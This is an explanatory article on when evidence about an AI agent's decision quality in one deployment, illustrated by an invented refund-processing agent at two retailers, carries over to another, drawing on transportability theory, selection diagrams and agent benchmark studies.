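# When evidence of an AI agent's good judgment in one deployment carries over to another

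## What it means for evidence about an agent to carry over

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf as well as answering questions. Organisations considering one rarely have evidence from their own operations. They have reviews from another company's customers, a score on a public benchmark, or a report of a successful pilot elsewhere. Medicine and the social sciences have studied for decades how far a result from one setting holds in another, mostly under the name of external validity, and their ideas apply to agents with small changes.

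Suppose retailer A uses an agent to decide refund claims. The agent reads the claim, the order history and any photographs, then approves or refuses the refund. Auditors at A re-examined a random sample of 1,000 of its decisions and found 880 correct under A's refund policy, a success rate of 88%. Retailer B is considering using the same agent and wants to know what to expect. The retailers are invented, but *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has just added refund-processing agents to its customer-service software.

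With 1,000 audited claims, the true figure at A is between about 86% and 90%, allowing for sampling error. Auditing ten thousand more claims at A would narrow that range but would not help determine whether the figure also holds at B.

### Agents, deployments and decision quality

Here, an agent is a rule that maps the information in a case to a decision. *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023) defines a decision policy this way and assigns each decision a loss, which can be money, harm or anything else we want less of. The rule may involve chance, so two identical claims can get different decisions. The model, its instructions, its tools and the written refund policy it works from together determine the rule. If B rewrites the instructions, B has a different agent, even if the vendor sells it under the same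 name.

A deployment is the setting in which the agent works, including its stream of cases, staff and customers. The evidence comes from A, the source deployment, and B's managers want a conclusion about B, the target deployment. Decision quality is the average value of the outcomes of an agent's decisions in a stated deployment, on a stated measure. If a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the agent's decision quality at A is 0.88. Measured in money, it could be quite different, because a wrongly refused phone case and a wrongly approved laptop count equally in the 0.88.

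Ek and Zachariah split what happens in a deployment into three factors: which cases arrive, what the policy decides in each, and what loss follows from that decision. The agent determines only the second. Decision quality therefore depends on both the agent and the deployment, and a claim such as "the agent is 88% accurate" is incomplete unless it names the deployment. They also warn that an average can hide the worst losses, and they prefer to calculate a limit that the loss in a future case will stay under with a stated probability. A retailer that fears rare, very expensive mistakes should ask for that limit as well as the average.

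### Four meanings of "good judgment"

When someone at A tells B that the agent has good judgment, the plainest reading is that it has a high success rate, such as deciding 88% of claims correctly. A buyer usually wants to know how much better the agent does than the existing procedure, which also depends on how good that procedure is. Suppose A's staff used to decide 80% of claims correctly, so the agent brought an improvement of 8 percentage points. B receives the same mix of claims, no harder to judge, and the agent decides 88% of them correctly there too. But B's staff are more experienced and get 93% right. Although the agent's success rate carried over, using it in place of B's staff would lead to 50 more wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims.

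Medical statisticians know a version of this problem. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out that one can measure a treatment's effect by either subtracting or dividing the outcomes with and without treatment. In their example, a treatment for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 of its former level, both in patients at mild risk and in patients at moderate risk. The ratio is the same in the two groups, but the difference is 6 fewer strokes per thousand patients in the mild group and 80 fewer per thousand in the moderate group.

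The refund figures at A happen to give the same ratio, since the staff erred on 20% of claims and the agent on 12%. What B should expect then depends heavily on which number B takes to be the stable one:

| What B assumes will carry over from A | Agent's implied error rate at B | Against B's staff, who err on 7% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's success rate, 88% | 12% | 5 points worse |
| The ratio of agent errors to staff errors, 0.6 | 4.2% | 2.8 points better |
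| The 8-point improvement | −1% | Impossible |

Colnet and colleagues argue that the difference is generally the easiest measure to carry over, because it requires adjusting for fewer features of the population. For yes-or-no outcomes they restrict part of that argument to certain baseline levels, and the last row of the table shows why. Using staff as the baseline adds a further difficulty. In a drug trial, "untreated" can mean much the same thing in every hospital, but the staffs of two retailers handle claims differently. B does better to estimate the agent's success rate on B's claims and audit its own staff separately.

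A conclusion that one agent does better than another is more modest than a conclusion about how often each succeeds. The ranking can carry over when the success rates do not, because harder claims may lower both agents' rates without changing their order. But the ranking can also reverse. Suppose the agent's 88% success rate at A combines 95% on claims for damaged goods, which make up four-fifths of the claims there, with 60% on claims where the customer and the courier disagree. A rival agent scores 90% and 75%, which comes to 87% at A. In a deployment where the two types are equally common, the rival leads by 82.5% to 77.5%, even though neither agent has changed.

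In the loosest sense, evidence carries over when it shows a general disposition to be careful or sensible wherever the agent is deployed. Researchers have begun to make such claims more testable. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds propensities, which are systematic tendencies, such as risk aversion, that can lead a model to make a wrong decision even when it is capable of making the right one.

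*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature of behaviour as a trait only if it passes three tests. A model's average on a task must be similar in two random halves of its runs, differences between models must recur across tasks with an average correlation of at least 0.3, and at least a tenth of the variation must lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. A correlation of 0.3 is a low threshold for prediction, since differences between models on one task would then account for less than a tenth of the variation between them on another.

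An agent with a perfectly stable disposition can still make good decisions in one deployment and bad ones in another. For example, an agent that gives customers the benefit of the doubt on returns will do well where nearly all doubtful claims are honest, but the same habit becomes expensive once organised fraudsters start making false claims.

### Internal and external validity

B should check whether the 88% is accurate for A before asking whether it holds elsewhere. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) calls an estimate internally valid when it is unbiased for the population that the study sampled, and externally valid when it is unbiased for a different setting, such as the target. If A's auditors had reviewed only decisions that customers appealed, the 88% would be wrong even for A. The 8-point improvement is easier to get wrong than the 88%. If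 A simplified its refund policy in the month it deployed the agent, some of the improvement came from the new policy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hazards specific to AI, including a model update during the study and people in the comparison group using the AI on their own initiative.

A related question is what "correct" means. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as part of construct validity, which is whether a measurement supports the meaning people attach to it. If the auditors read the agent's explanation before deciding, the 88% partly measures how persuasive the explanations are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which covers agent benchmarks, instead uses "internal validity" for the match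 between a score and the capability behind it, and "external validity" for the step from that capability to the deployment.

Definitions of external validity also differ in strictness. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) cites two. Campbell and Stanley (1963) asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. Under Manski's stricter definition, an experiment has external validity if its treatment group shows the same distribution of outcomes as an actual programme would. By that standard, A's audit lacks external validity for B if B's distribution of outcomes differs at all, even if B could calculate its own figure by correcting A's. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) applies the term to policies instead of findings, and defines an externally valid policy as one that performs well in populations unlike the experimental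 one. An agent might meet that definition even if its 88% holds only at A.

Degtiar and Rose also distinguish generalizing results from transporting them. Researchers generalize when the study population is part of the target population, and transport when it lies at least partly outside. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) makes the same distinction between trials nested in the target population and trials that are not. Going from 1,000 audited claims to all of A's claims is generalizing, which random sampling justifies. Going from A to B is transporting. B's claims could not have been selected for A's audit, so random sampling can't justify the inference, and we need an assumption about how the two retailers resemble each other. Degtiar and Rose note that statistical adjustment can't account for a feature that separates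 the two settings completely, as when results from teaching hospitals are applied to community clinics. Similarly, if A sells only online and B only in shops, A's records contain no shop claims to use in the adjustment.

### Variables, mechanisms and do(x)

To state such an assumption precisely, Pearl and Bareinboim use a few terms from the theory of causal models. Variables are whatever can differ from claim to claim, such as the type of goods, the evidence on file, the decision and the money lost. A mechanism is the process that sets the value of one variable given its causes. The money lost, for instance, depends on the decision and on whether the claim was genuine. A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow running into it from each of its direct causes. Leaving out an arrow from the day of the week to the money lost means assuming that the day makes no difference to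 the loss once the direct causes are held fixed.

Some causes are not recorded in any data. Before the agent came, A's staff took claims by telephone and could hear a caller hesitate, which the file did not record. The caller's honesty therefore influenced both the decision and the loss. Pearl and Bareinboim mark an unobserved common cause like this with a dashed arc between the two variables. Suppose 100 past claims look identical on file, but 80 are genuine and 20 are false. The staff approved 76 of the genuine claims and 4 of the false ones, so 5% of the claims they approved were false and lost A money. An agent that sees only the file cannot tell the 100 claims apart. If it approves them all, 20% of the claims it approves will be false.

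The notation do(x) distinguishes the two percentages. It means that x is set from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Formally, this replaces the equation for that variable with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the example, P(loss | approve) is 5%, the rate among claims that the staff chose to approve, while P(loss | do(approve)) is 20%, the rate if someone approves every claim regardless of how the caller sounds. A randomized experiment measures the second probability directly, because a coin toss sets the decision and the caller's voice doesn't affect it.

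Handing refunds to an agent is the same kind of intervention, except that it replaces the decision mechanism with a new rule instead of a constant. Ideally, it leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Moving the agent from A to B requires knowing which surrounding mechanisms the two retailers share, and this cannot be learned from A's results alone. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writing on external validity consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and seldom offers "licensing assumptions" under which a transfer would be legitimate. They instead write the assumptions into the graph and use it to derive a transport formula, which combines results from the source with data from the target.

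### What reviews, benchmarks and pilots record

Customer reviews record how the people who chose to write them felt about their own cases. Customers have more reason to leave five stars when the agent approves a false claim than when it rightly refuses one. A high average rating may well accompany good decisions, but the connection between satisfaction and decision quality is another mechanism that can differ between retailers.

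A benchmark records performance on a fixed list of tasks under a fixed scoring procedure. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the list, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. One model can clearly outscore another on the list even when the same data don't show which is better on the wider set. In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model often plays the customer. The results in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), for example, were established only for 30 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with simulated users. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, warns readers not to expect its specific figures to transfer to other settings. A benchmark also doesn't show B whether an agent would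 be an improvement unless human staff attempt the same tasks.

A pilot puts the agent to work on real cases for a limited time in one place. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a similar contrast in a NIST evaluation programme. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, while field testing observes it in realistic scenarios with human users. Evaluators can see customers learning which phrases get a claim approved, or staff overruling the agent, only when real people are involved. If the retailer assigns claims at random to the agent or to its staff, the pilot also measures any improvement over the staff.

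Mukundan and colleagues caution that an improvement may not be due to the AI alone. In their example, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested, and the clinicians may have caught the model's mistakes. Likewise, if a supervisor at A spent the pilot quietly reversing the agent's worst refusals, part of the pilot's success was the supervisor's work, and B would need someone to do the same job.

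## The causal conditions for carrying a result to a new setting

Retailer B can't calculate anything from a list of every difference between itself and A, such as the goods they sell or the supervisors they employ. All retailers differ in some way, so such a list would count against every transfer of results, including those that work. Much guidance on evaluating AI takes this form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, for instance, correctly warns that a study of one model version, on a narrow task, with people used to AI, may not transfer to another model, another task or less experienced users.

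Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they offer three reasons why this preference for warnings persists. First, listing threats makes researchers look careful, while stating what would make a transfer valid makes them seem to endorse it. Second, a clearly stated assumption attracts criticism because readers can immediately think of ways it might fail. Third, anyone can describe a threat in ordinary language, but a precise assumption about two settings requires a notation for what they have in common. Pearl and Bareinboim propose the selection diagram as that notation.

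### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram starts from a causal graph that the source and target settings share. In this graph, a function f sets each variable from its direct causes and from background factors U outside the model. The analyst adds a square node, labelled S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism, meaning f or the distribution of U, might differ between the settings. If B's customers may be older than A's, for example, an S node points to age.

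The analyst draws a node at any mechanism they are unwilling to assume is the same in both settings, even if they don't know that it differs. Leaving a node out is the stronger assumption, because it asserts that the mechanism is identical. If B's managers draw no node at "money lost", they assert that a given decision on a given kind of claim costs both retailers the same amount. Anyone who has read both companies' supplier contracts can dispute that.

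Drawing a node at every variable would be the most cautious choice, but it would make A's evidence useless. The two retailers would have no known mechanism in common, so B would have to work out everything from its own data.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, state a condition that the earlier work left implicit. Each variable must have the same direct causes in both settings, although the functions that relate it to those causes may differ in any way. If an influence exists only in the target, the analyst can start from the target's graph instead.

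### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment affects patients in each age group. Nobody has run the trial in New York, where people are older on average and researchers have only ordinary records. The numbers here are invented. Under treatment, 70% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover. Half the patients in Los Angeles are younger, so 55% of those treated there recover. In New York, only a fifth are younger.

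If the cities differ only in what determines people's ages, an S node points to age and none points to recovery. The recovery rate in each age group then holds in New York too, and only the weights change:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is recovery, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. The formula gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. Demographers have made this adjustment, called standardization, for about a century. The selection diagram adds a way to tell when it is valid.

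In the second example, neither city has recorded age. Researchers know only each patient's language proficiency, which affects neither treatment nor recovery but tends to increase with age. Suppose 20% of younger people and 80% of older people in Los Angeles are proficient. Among treated patients there, 46% of those who are proficient recover, compared with 64% of the others, only because most proficient patients are older. A survey finds that 68% of New Yorkers are proficient, compared with 50% of people in Los Angeles.

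The survey result of 68% could arise in two ways. New Yorkers may be no older than Angelenos but learn the language earlier, so that 56% of the younger ones are already proficient. In that case the treatment works as well in New York as in Los Angeles, and the formula is P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). Or New Yorkers may learn the language at the same ages as Angelenos, but four-fifths of New Yorkers are in the older group.

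| Why 68% of New Yorkers are proficient | True recovery rate in New York | Los Angeles rate, unadjusted | Los Angeles rate, reweighted by proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn earlier | 55% | 55% | 52% |
| They are older | 46% | 55% | 52% |

Reweighting by proficiency gives the wrong answer in both cases, because it corrects for an irrelevant difference in the first and for only part of a relevant difference in the second. More survey data on proficiency wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, because they differ only in where the S node belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability a causal rather than a statistical notion.

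The third example concerns a biomarker on the causal path, meaning that the treatment changes the marker and the marker in turn affects the disease. Researchers often use such a marker in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure. The relation between treatment and marker may later change. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, for instance, manufacturers start selling other products that lower it. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment, the formula becomes:

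P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights now come from treated New Yorkers, not the whole city. Suppose 90% of treated patients stay healthy if their marker is low and 60% if it is high. Then 75% of treated New Yorkers will stay healthy if the marker is low in half of them. But if few New Yorkers take the treatment, the marker might be low in only 23% of the whole city, and using that figure would wrongly give 67%. Ordinary records can supply the right weights as long as no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and how high the marker is. Otherwise New York needs its own experiment, but only to measure how the treatment affects the marker.

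Appeals are a variable like this in the refund case. Some customers appeal after a refusal, and appeals cost money. If B's customers appeal more readily than A's, B should weight A's cost figures by the share of refused customers at B who appeal, not by the share of all customers who do.

### When a transport formula exists

Pearl and Bareinboim call a result directly transportable when it is the same in both settings, as when New Yorkers differ only in learning the language earlier. Only this case meets Manski's strict definition of external validity. A result is trivially transportable when the target's own records are enough to calculate it. If no hidden factor had influenced both the staff's decisions and the losses at B, B could calculate what each decision costs there from its past claims, without A's experiments.

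Most useful cases combine evidence from both settings. The analyst finds the right combination using the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rules let the analyst add or drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, and add or drop an action, each under a condition the analyst can check on the graph.

The quantity to estimate is P(y | do(x), s), where s means "in the target". By the central theorem, it is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn it into an expression in which s appears only in terms without a do. This works because the source experiment supplies any term that has a do but no s, and the target's records supply any term that has an s but no do. A term with both would describe an experiment in the target, which nobody has run.

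The age example takes three steps:

1. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(x), s) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s).
2. No S node points to recovery, so once treatment and age are fixed, the city makes no difference. The first term becomes P(y | do(x), z), which the Los Angeles trial measured.
3. Treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The second term becomes P(z | s), the share of each age group in New York's records.

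Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, stresses that such a formula is useful in practice because it determines what researchers have to measure in each place. In New York, they need only the age distribution of the population.

Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the do-calculus, with ordinary probability, can derive a transport formula for a causal effect whenever one exists, and they gave an algorithm that finds it. This completeness result means that when the algorithm fails, no formula exists for a more ingenious analyst to find. In that case, there are always two possible worlds that match on everything observed in both settings and on every experiment in the source, but differ in the effect in the target.

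Their smallest example of failure has a decision, an outcome, a hidden cause of both, and an S node at the outcome. A version with refunds shows why no amount of data from the source helps. Suppose B's staff can always hear on the telephone whether a customer is honest, so they never approve a false claim. A has tested decisions at random and knows that approving a false claim costs it $100. The cost to B may be different, but B's records contain no such approvals, so they would look the same whether the mistake cost B $100 or $300. An agent that can't hear the customer will make this mistake, and how well it decides at B depends on a cost that neither retailer knows.

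The completeness result holds only when the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships among the variables. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis because any variable might be an effect modifier, a feature that changes how well a decision turns out. If B's managers assumed that every mistake costs B exactly twice what it costs A, they could still calculate an answer.

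This was at issue when Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors argued that selection diagrams are of little help in thinking about effects that vary between groups. Pearl (2019), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied that their examples depend on constraints on the equation for the outcome, and that the results follow once the analyst adds those constraints to the model. The assumption that the ratio of agent errors to staff errors is the same at both retailers is a constraint of this kind, and someone still has to defend it. If no such constraint is believable, B may still be able to calculate a range.

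### The three factors of an agent's decision quality

A drug trial compares fixed actions, but an agent follows a decision rule, choosing its action according to the case. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) evaluates such a rule by averaging the effects of the fixed actions, each weighted by how often the rule would choose it. In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) apply the same idea to transport. They separate the rule itself from the consequences of each fixed decision, and prove that the rule's effect is transportable exactly when those consequences are.

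Let c be the information in a case, d a decision, Y the value of the outcome, and π(d | c) the probability that the agent makes decision d when it sees c. Then:

Decision quality in the target = Σ_c P*(c) Σ_d π(d | c) E[Y | do(d), c]

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, use the same product to estimate how a new policy would do on a new population from records of an old policy. The three factors are the ones that Ek and Zachariah distinguish, and for the refund agent they come from different places:

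| Factor | Where B can get it | What B has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix: how often each kind of claim arrives | B's own claim records | Using the agent won't change which claims arrive |
| The agent's choices: what it decides on each kind of claim | A's logs, or the agent itself | The agent at B is the same agent and treats the same facts in the same way |
| The consequences of those choices | A's audited outcomes | The same decision on the same kind of claim turns out equally well, on average, at both retailers |

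The formula doesn't include the habits of A's former staff. Pearl and Bareinboim show that an S node pointing only at the decision can be ignored when the evidence is experimental, because the experiment overrides whatever normally determines the decision.

The assumption about the agent's choices can fail even if B installs identical software, because c covers everything the agent reads, including wording that ought to be irrelevant. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave language models seven simple economic problems, such as dividing a sum of money or choosing a lottery, and described each one in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a predictive model to the choices and payoffs under some descriptions, then compared its performance on a new description with that of a model fitted directly to that description.

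The gap between the predictions and the choices averaged 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the gap is the most that any score between 0 and 1 could differ when calculated from one rather than the other. The average was 0.052 for lotteries but 0.525 for two games that involve generosity and trust. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had gaps of 0.049 to 0.129 on three games, though the best of the other models came close to it or did better on each. All the models are small or old by current standards, so the figures don't predict how a 2026 refund agent would behave. But they are a reason for B to check how the agent handles B's claim forms before relying on A's logs.

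The assumption about consequences is harder to check, because some causes of the outcome may not be on file. A hidden cause stops the result from carrying over when it is more or less common at B than at A. If 20% of the claims that look alike on file are false at both retailers, A's average losses already reflect that. But if 40% of them are false at B, approving them all will lose money twice as often as it did at A, even though the files, the agent and its decisions are the same.

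How A collected its evidence also matters. Losses under A's staff are a poor guide because the staff could hear the callers. An agent that reads only the file gives better evidence. Nothing outside the file influences its decisions, so the outcomes of its approvals show the effect of approving that kind of claim.

A's evidence must also have adequate support, meaning it must include the kinds of claim B receives and the decisions the agent would make on them. Kato and colleagues state this as an upper limit on how much more common any kind of case can be in the target than in the source. Suppose 5 of A's 1,000 audited claims concern furniture, while furniture makes up 30% of claims at B. Each of the five would count 60 times as much in the estimate for B as it did at A, so one unusual claim could change the result.

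B can reweight A's audited claims to match its own mix of claim types, or it can build a model that predicts outcomes from a claim's details and apply it to its own claims. Either approach can go wrong. Kato and colleagues combine the two so that, in large samples, the answer is right if either the weights or the outcome model is right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adapts this approach to evaluations of generative AI, where the people who supply ratings may also be unrepresentative. None of these methods protects against a hidden cause that differs between A and B.

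Finally, the formula treats c as fixed before the agent decides, but in a conversation the customer's next message depends partly on what the agent just said. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the conversation history alone can't reveal the process that produces later messages, because these also depend on the interface and the workflow.

Correa and Bareinboim's method can handle decisions made in sequence. In one of their examples, a hospital wants to evaluate a new protocol with two treatments, where the second depends on a condition that may appear after the first. No single study is enough, so the method combines data from two other hospitals. One hospital's data show how often the condition appears after the first treatment, and the other's show survival after both treatments. The new protocol supplies the treatment probabilities.

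A refund agent that first asks for a photograph and then decides has the same structure. B might learn from one retailer how many customers send the photograph and from another how decisions turn out afterwards, provided that both findings also hold at B.

### How a change in case mix reverses a ranking

Suppose all these assumptions hold and only the case mix differs. As before, A's agent is right on 95% of routine claims, such as those for damaged goods, and on 60% of disputed ones. B is also considering a second agent, which A has tested on the same claims. It is right on 85% of routine claims and 80% of disputed ones. These percentages already combine each agent's choices with their consequences, so B only has to weight them by its own mix of routine and disputed claims.

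| | Routine claims | Disputed claims | At A (80% routine, 20% disputed) | At B (40% routine, 60% disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent | 95% | 60% | 88% | 74% |
| Challenger | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82% |

A's agent is 4 points better at A but 8 points worse at B. B would therefore be wrong to copy A's choice, even though A's audit contained no mistake and the choice was right for A.

The two agents do equally well when a third of claims are disputed. If B's managers only want to know which agent is better, they need to find out whether more or less than a third of their claims are disputed, and a rough count may be enough. Predicting an agent's success rate takes a more precise count.

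Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain. Only about 200 of A's 1,000 audited claims were disputed, but they determine most of the estimate for B. The range for A's agent widens from 86% to 90% at A to about 70% to 78% at B. A's auditors would help B more by auditing more disputed claims than by enlarging the whole sample.

Rankings of real agents change from one set of tasks to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Differences in case mix could explain this, though the benchmarks may also define success differently.

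### When a case label is only a proxy

B's managers can't rely on the labels in their records to show that the 88% applies to them unchanged, because A and B label claims differently. If B's records showed 80% of claims labelled "routine" and 20% "disputed", the formula would give 88% with the label as c. But at A, a trained clerk reads each claim before labelling it. At B, the software marks a claim as routine unless the courier has filed an objection, and a third of the claims it marks as routine are really disputed.

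Two-thirds of the claims labelled routine at B are routine, and A's agent gets 95% of those right. The other third are actually disputed, and it gets 60% of those right, so its success rate on claims labelled routine is about 83%. Including the claims labelled disputed, its success rate is 0.8 × 83.3% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 79%. The same calculation gives about 83% for the challenger. The two retailers label the same share of claims as disputed, but 47% of B's claims are actually disputed, so the ranking reverses again.

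The label corresponds to language proficiency in the New York example, and it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of adjusting when no adjustment is needed. If B's software labelled 60% of claims as disputed because it was oversensitive, while the real mix was the same as A's, an agent that reads the claim and ignores the label would get 88% right. Reweighting by label would predict 74%. To tell whether an adjustment is necessary, B has to know how each retailer assigns the label as well as how often the label appears.

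Khosrowi (*Extrapolation of causal effects*, 2019) makes this point about proxies in general. Some economists hope to deal with deep differences between populations by adjusting for observable features correlated with them. Khosrowi replies that this requires knowing how the proxy relates to the underlying difference and whether that relation is the same in both populations. For refund labels, B can check this with modest effort by having someone who knows A's definitions read a few hundred of B's claims, but a customer's honesty is much harder to observe.

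### Does the theory demand too much knowledge?

Critics object that nobody has the knowledge needed to draw a selection diagram. Khosrowi separates three levels at which populations can differ. The features that modify an effect may be more common in one population, they may modify the effect by a different amount, or the causal structure may be different. Reweighting addresses only the first kind of difference.

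In Khosrowi's example, extra lessons help pupils benefit from school in one population, but in another, classmates look down on pupils who need them, and those pupils' results suffer. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then shift the prediction in the wrong direction. Similarly, a request for a photograph might help resolve disputes at A but drive honest customers away at B.

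In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) criticises Bareinboim and Pearl, among others. Their method shows which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but it doesn't provide evidence for the assumptions, and gathering that evidence may be expensive or impossible. Khosrowi also mentions Marcellesi's defence that an abstract method only has to state the conditions for a valid transfer, and that finding out whether they hold is a separate job.

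Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. They answer that any principled attempt to draw causal conclusions from observational data requires much the same kind of knowledge. A manager at B who copies the 88% from A's report without drawing a diagram still assumes that the differences between the retailers either don't affect the success rate or cancel each other out. That assumption is stronger than those in most diagrams B might draw, and nobody at B is likely to question it because nobody has written it down. Mukundan and colleagues similarly conclude that any claim about the probability of an AI system's future performance rests on assumptions that connect the test data with future use.

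This reply shows that B can't avoid making assumptions, but those assumptions may still be false. The reply also doesn't address Khosrowi's further argument, which is based on a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To justify using A's evidence, B may have to learn so much about its own deployment that it could answer the question without A. For example, if B can confirm that the agent's decisions turn out equally well there only by letting it decide 1,000 of B's claims and auditing the results, then B has measured the success rate directly. In the 2021 paper, Khosrowi treats this as a matter of degree and suggests asking how much the conclusion would change if the original evidence had been different.

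By that test, A's audit still matters a good deal in the refund example. If the audit had shown that A's agent decides 30% of disputed claims correctly instead of 60%, the prediction for B would fall from 74% to 56%. B only has to count its claims by type, which it can do in an afternoon without installing the agent. The circle is a more serious problem for predicting the consequences of decisions, because B can't learn from a count whether its customers are as honest as A's, or what they will do once software starts refusing their refunds.

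## Which features of the two deployments must match

Under the transport formula, a difference between the two retailers can change the result for B only by changing which claims arrive, what the agent decides, or what follows from the decision. B's managers can therefore leave other differences out of the comparison.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) studies models that predict medical outcomes. It calls a feature a prediction error modifier if the model's average error varies with it. Such a feature matters when its distribution differs between the two populations. If the agent decides 88% of claims correctly whether the customer is 25 or 65, then a difference in customers' ages between A and B doesn't matter, however large it is.

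When the deployments differ in features that matter, reweighting the source evidence to match the target's mix of cases is enough if similar cases have similar outcomes in both deployments and the source evidence covers every kind of case in the target. This works even if the model isn't good, so it suits a buyer who only wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

A difference can therefore be harmless, it can be correctable with data the retailers already hold, or it can leave B unable to get an answer without new data.

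| Feature | Factor of the formula | Harmless | Correctable | Fatal without new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of case | Case mix | B gets more claims at weekends, when the agent does no worse | B gets more disputed claims | B sells made-to-measure goods, which A never sold |
| Information and tools | The agent's choices | B's files hold a loyalty number that the agent never receives | More of B's claims lack a photograph, as some of A's did | The agent could always look up courier scans at A, but can't at B |
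| Model, instructions and software | The agent's choices | B archives closed claims in a different program | B will use a version that handled some of A's audited claims | The vendor has replaced the model |
| People | Case mix and consequences | B's reviewers sit in another city but work the same way | B has more new reviewers, and A recorded who reviewed each claim | B has no reviewers, and A kept only the final decisions |
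| Rules and costs | The value of the consequences, and sometimes the agent's choices | B has a higher refund cap, but no claim at either retailer comes near it | A wrong approval costs B more | B has a time limit, and A has none |
| Period | All of them | B starts a week after A's audit ended | B starts before Christmas, and A's audit covers a full year | Fraudsters have since learned to fake photographs of damage |

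### The kinds of case

The kind of case can matter far more than the choice of agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three AI models, each run with three sets of surrounding software, on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences in software 0.3%. These shares depend on what the testers chose to compare. For example, adding a very weak model would have raised the models' share.

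In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) found similarly uneven results when four language models acted as agents for a simulated bank, handling fee refunds, disputed payments and withdrawals from loan agreements. Each model went through 156 cases in five software set-ups. In a standard set-up, where the model calls one tool at a time, the agents handled every identity check correctly but only 67% of withdrawals from loan agreements, often because they miscounted the 14 days customers have to withdraw.

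Huyut used mid-sized models with reasoning switched off, so a stronger agent might count correctly. But a retailer that buys an agent like these should find out how many of its claims depend on a time limit, which sorting the claims by product wouldn't show.

### The information and tools the agent has

If 10% of A's claims and 40% of B's lack a photograph, B can reweight A's results to match its own mix of claims, provided photographs are missing for similar reasons. Perhaps customers at A leave them out only when they have something to hide, while B's website has no upload button. Claims without photographs would then be mostly honest at B, and A's results for such claims would be misleading.

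A missing tool is worse, because none of A's claims show how the agent decides without it. Even the same information can have a different effect if the agent has to find it. In one of Huyut's set-ups, the agents could read the bank's manual only through a search tool. They broke a rule in 17.1% of the 111 episodes in which the search found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the other 513. Some of that gap may arise because unusual requests are harder both to handle and to search for. However, the agents made no mistakes with customers in financial difficulty or with the screening of transfers when the whole manual was in their instructions, whereas with the search tool they got 16% of the financial difficulty cases and 10% of the screening cases wrong.

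Extra information doesn't always help. When Huyut added 80 harmless entries of customer history, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. B's fuller files therefore don't guarantee that A's figure is a minimum for B.

### Model version, instructions and surrounding software

Engineers call the software around a model its harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as the procedures that determine what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the episode ends. Under this definition, an agent is a model and a harness together.

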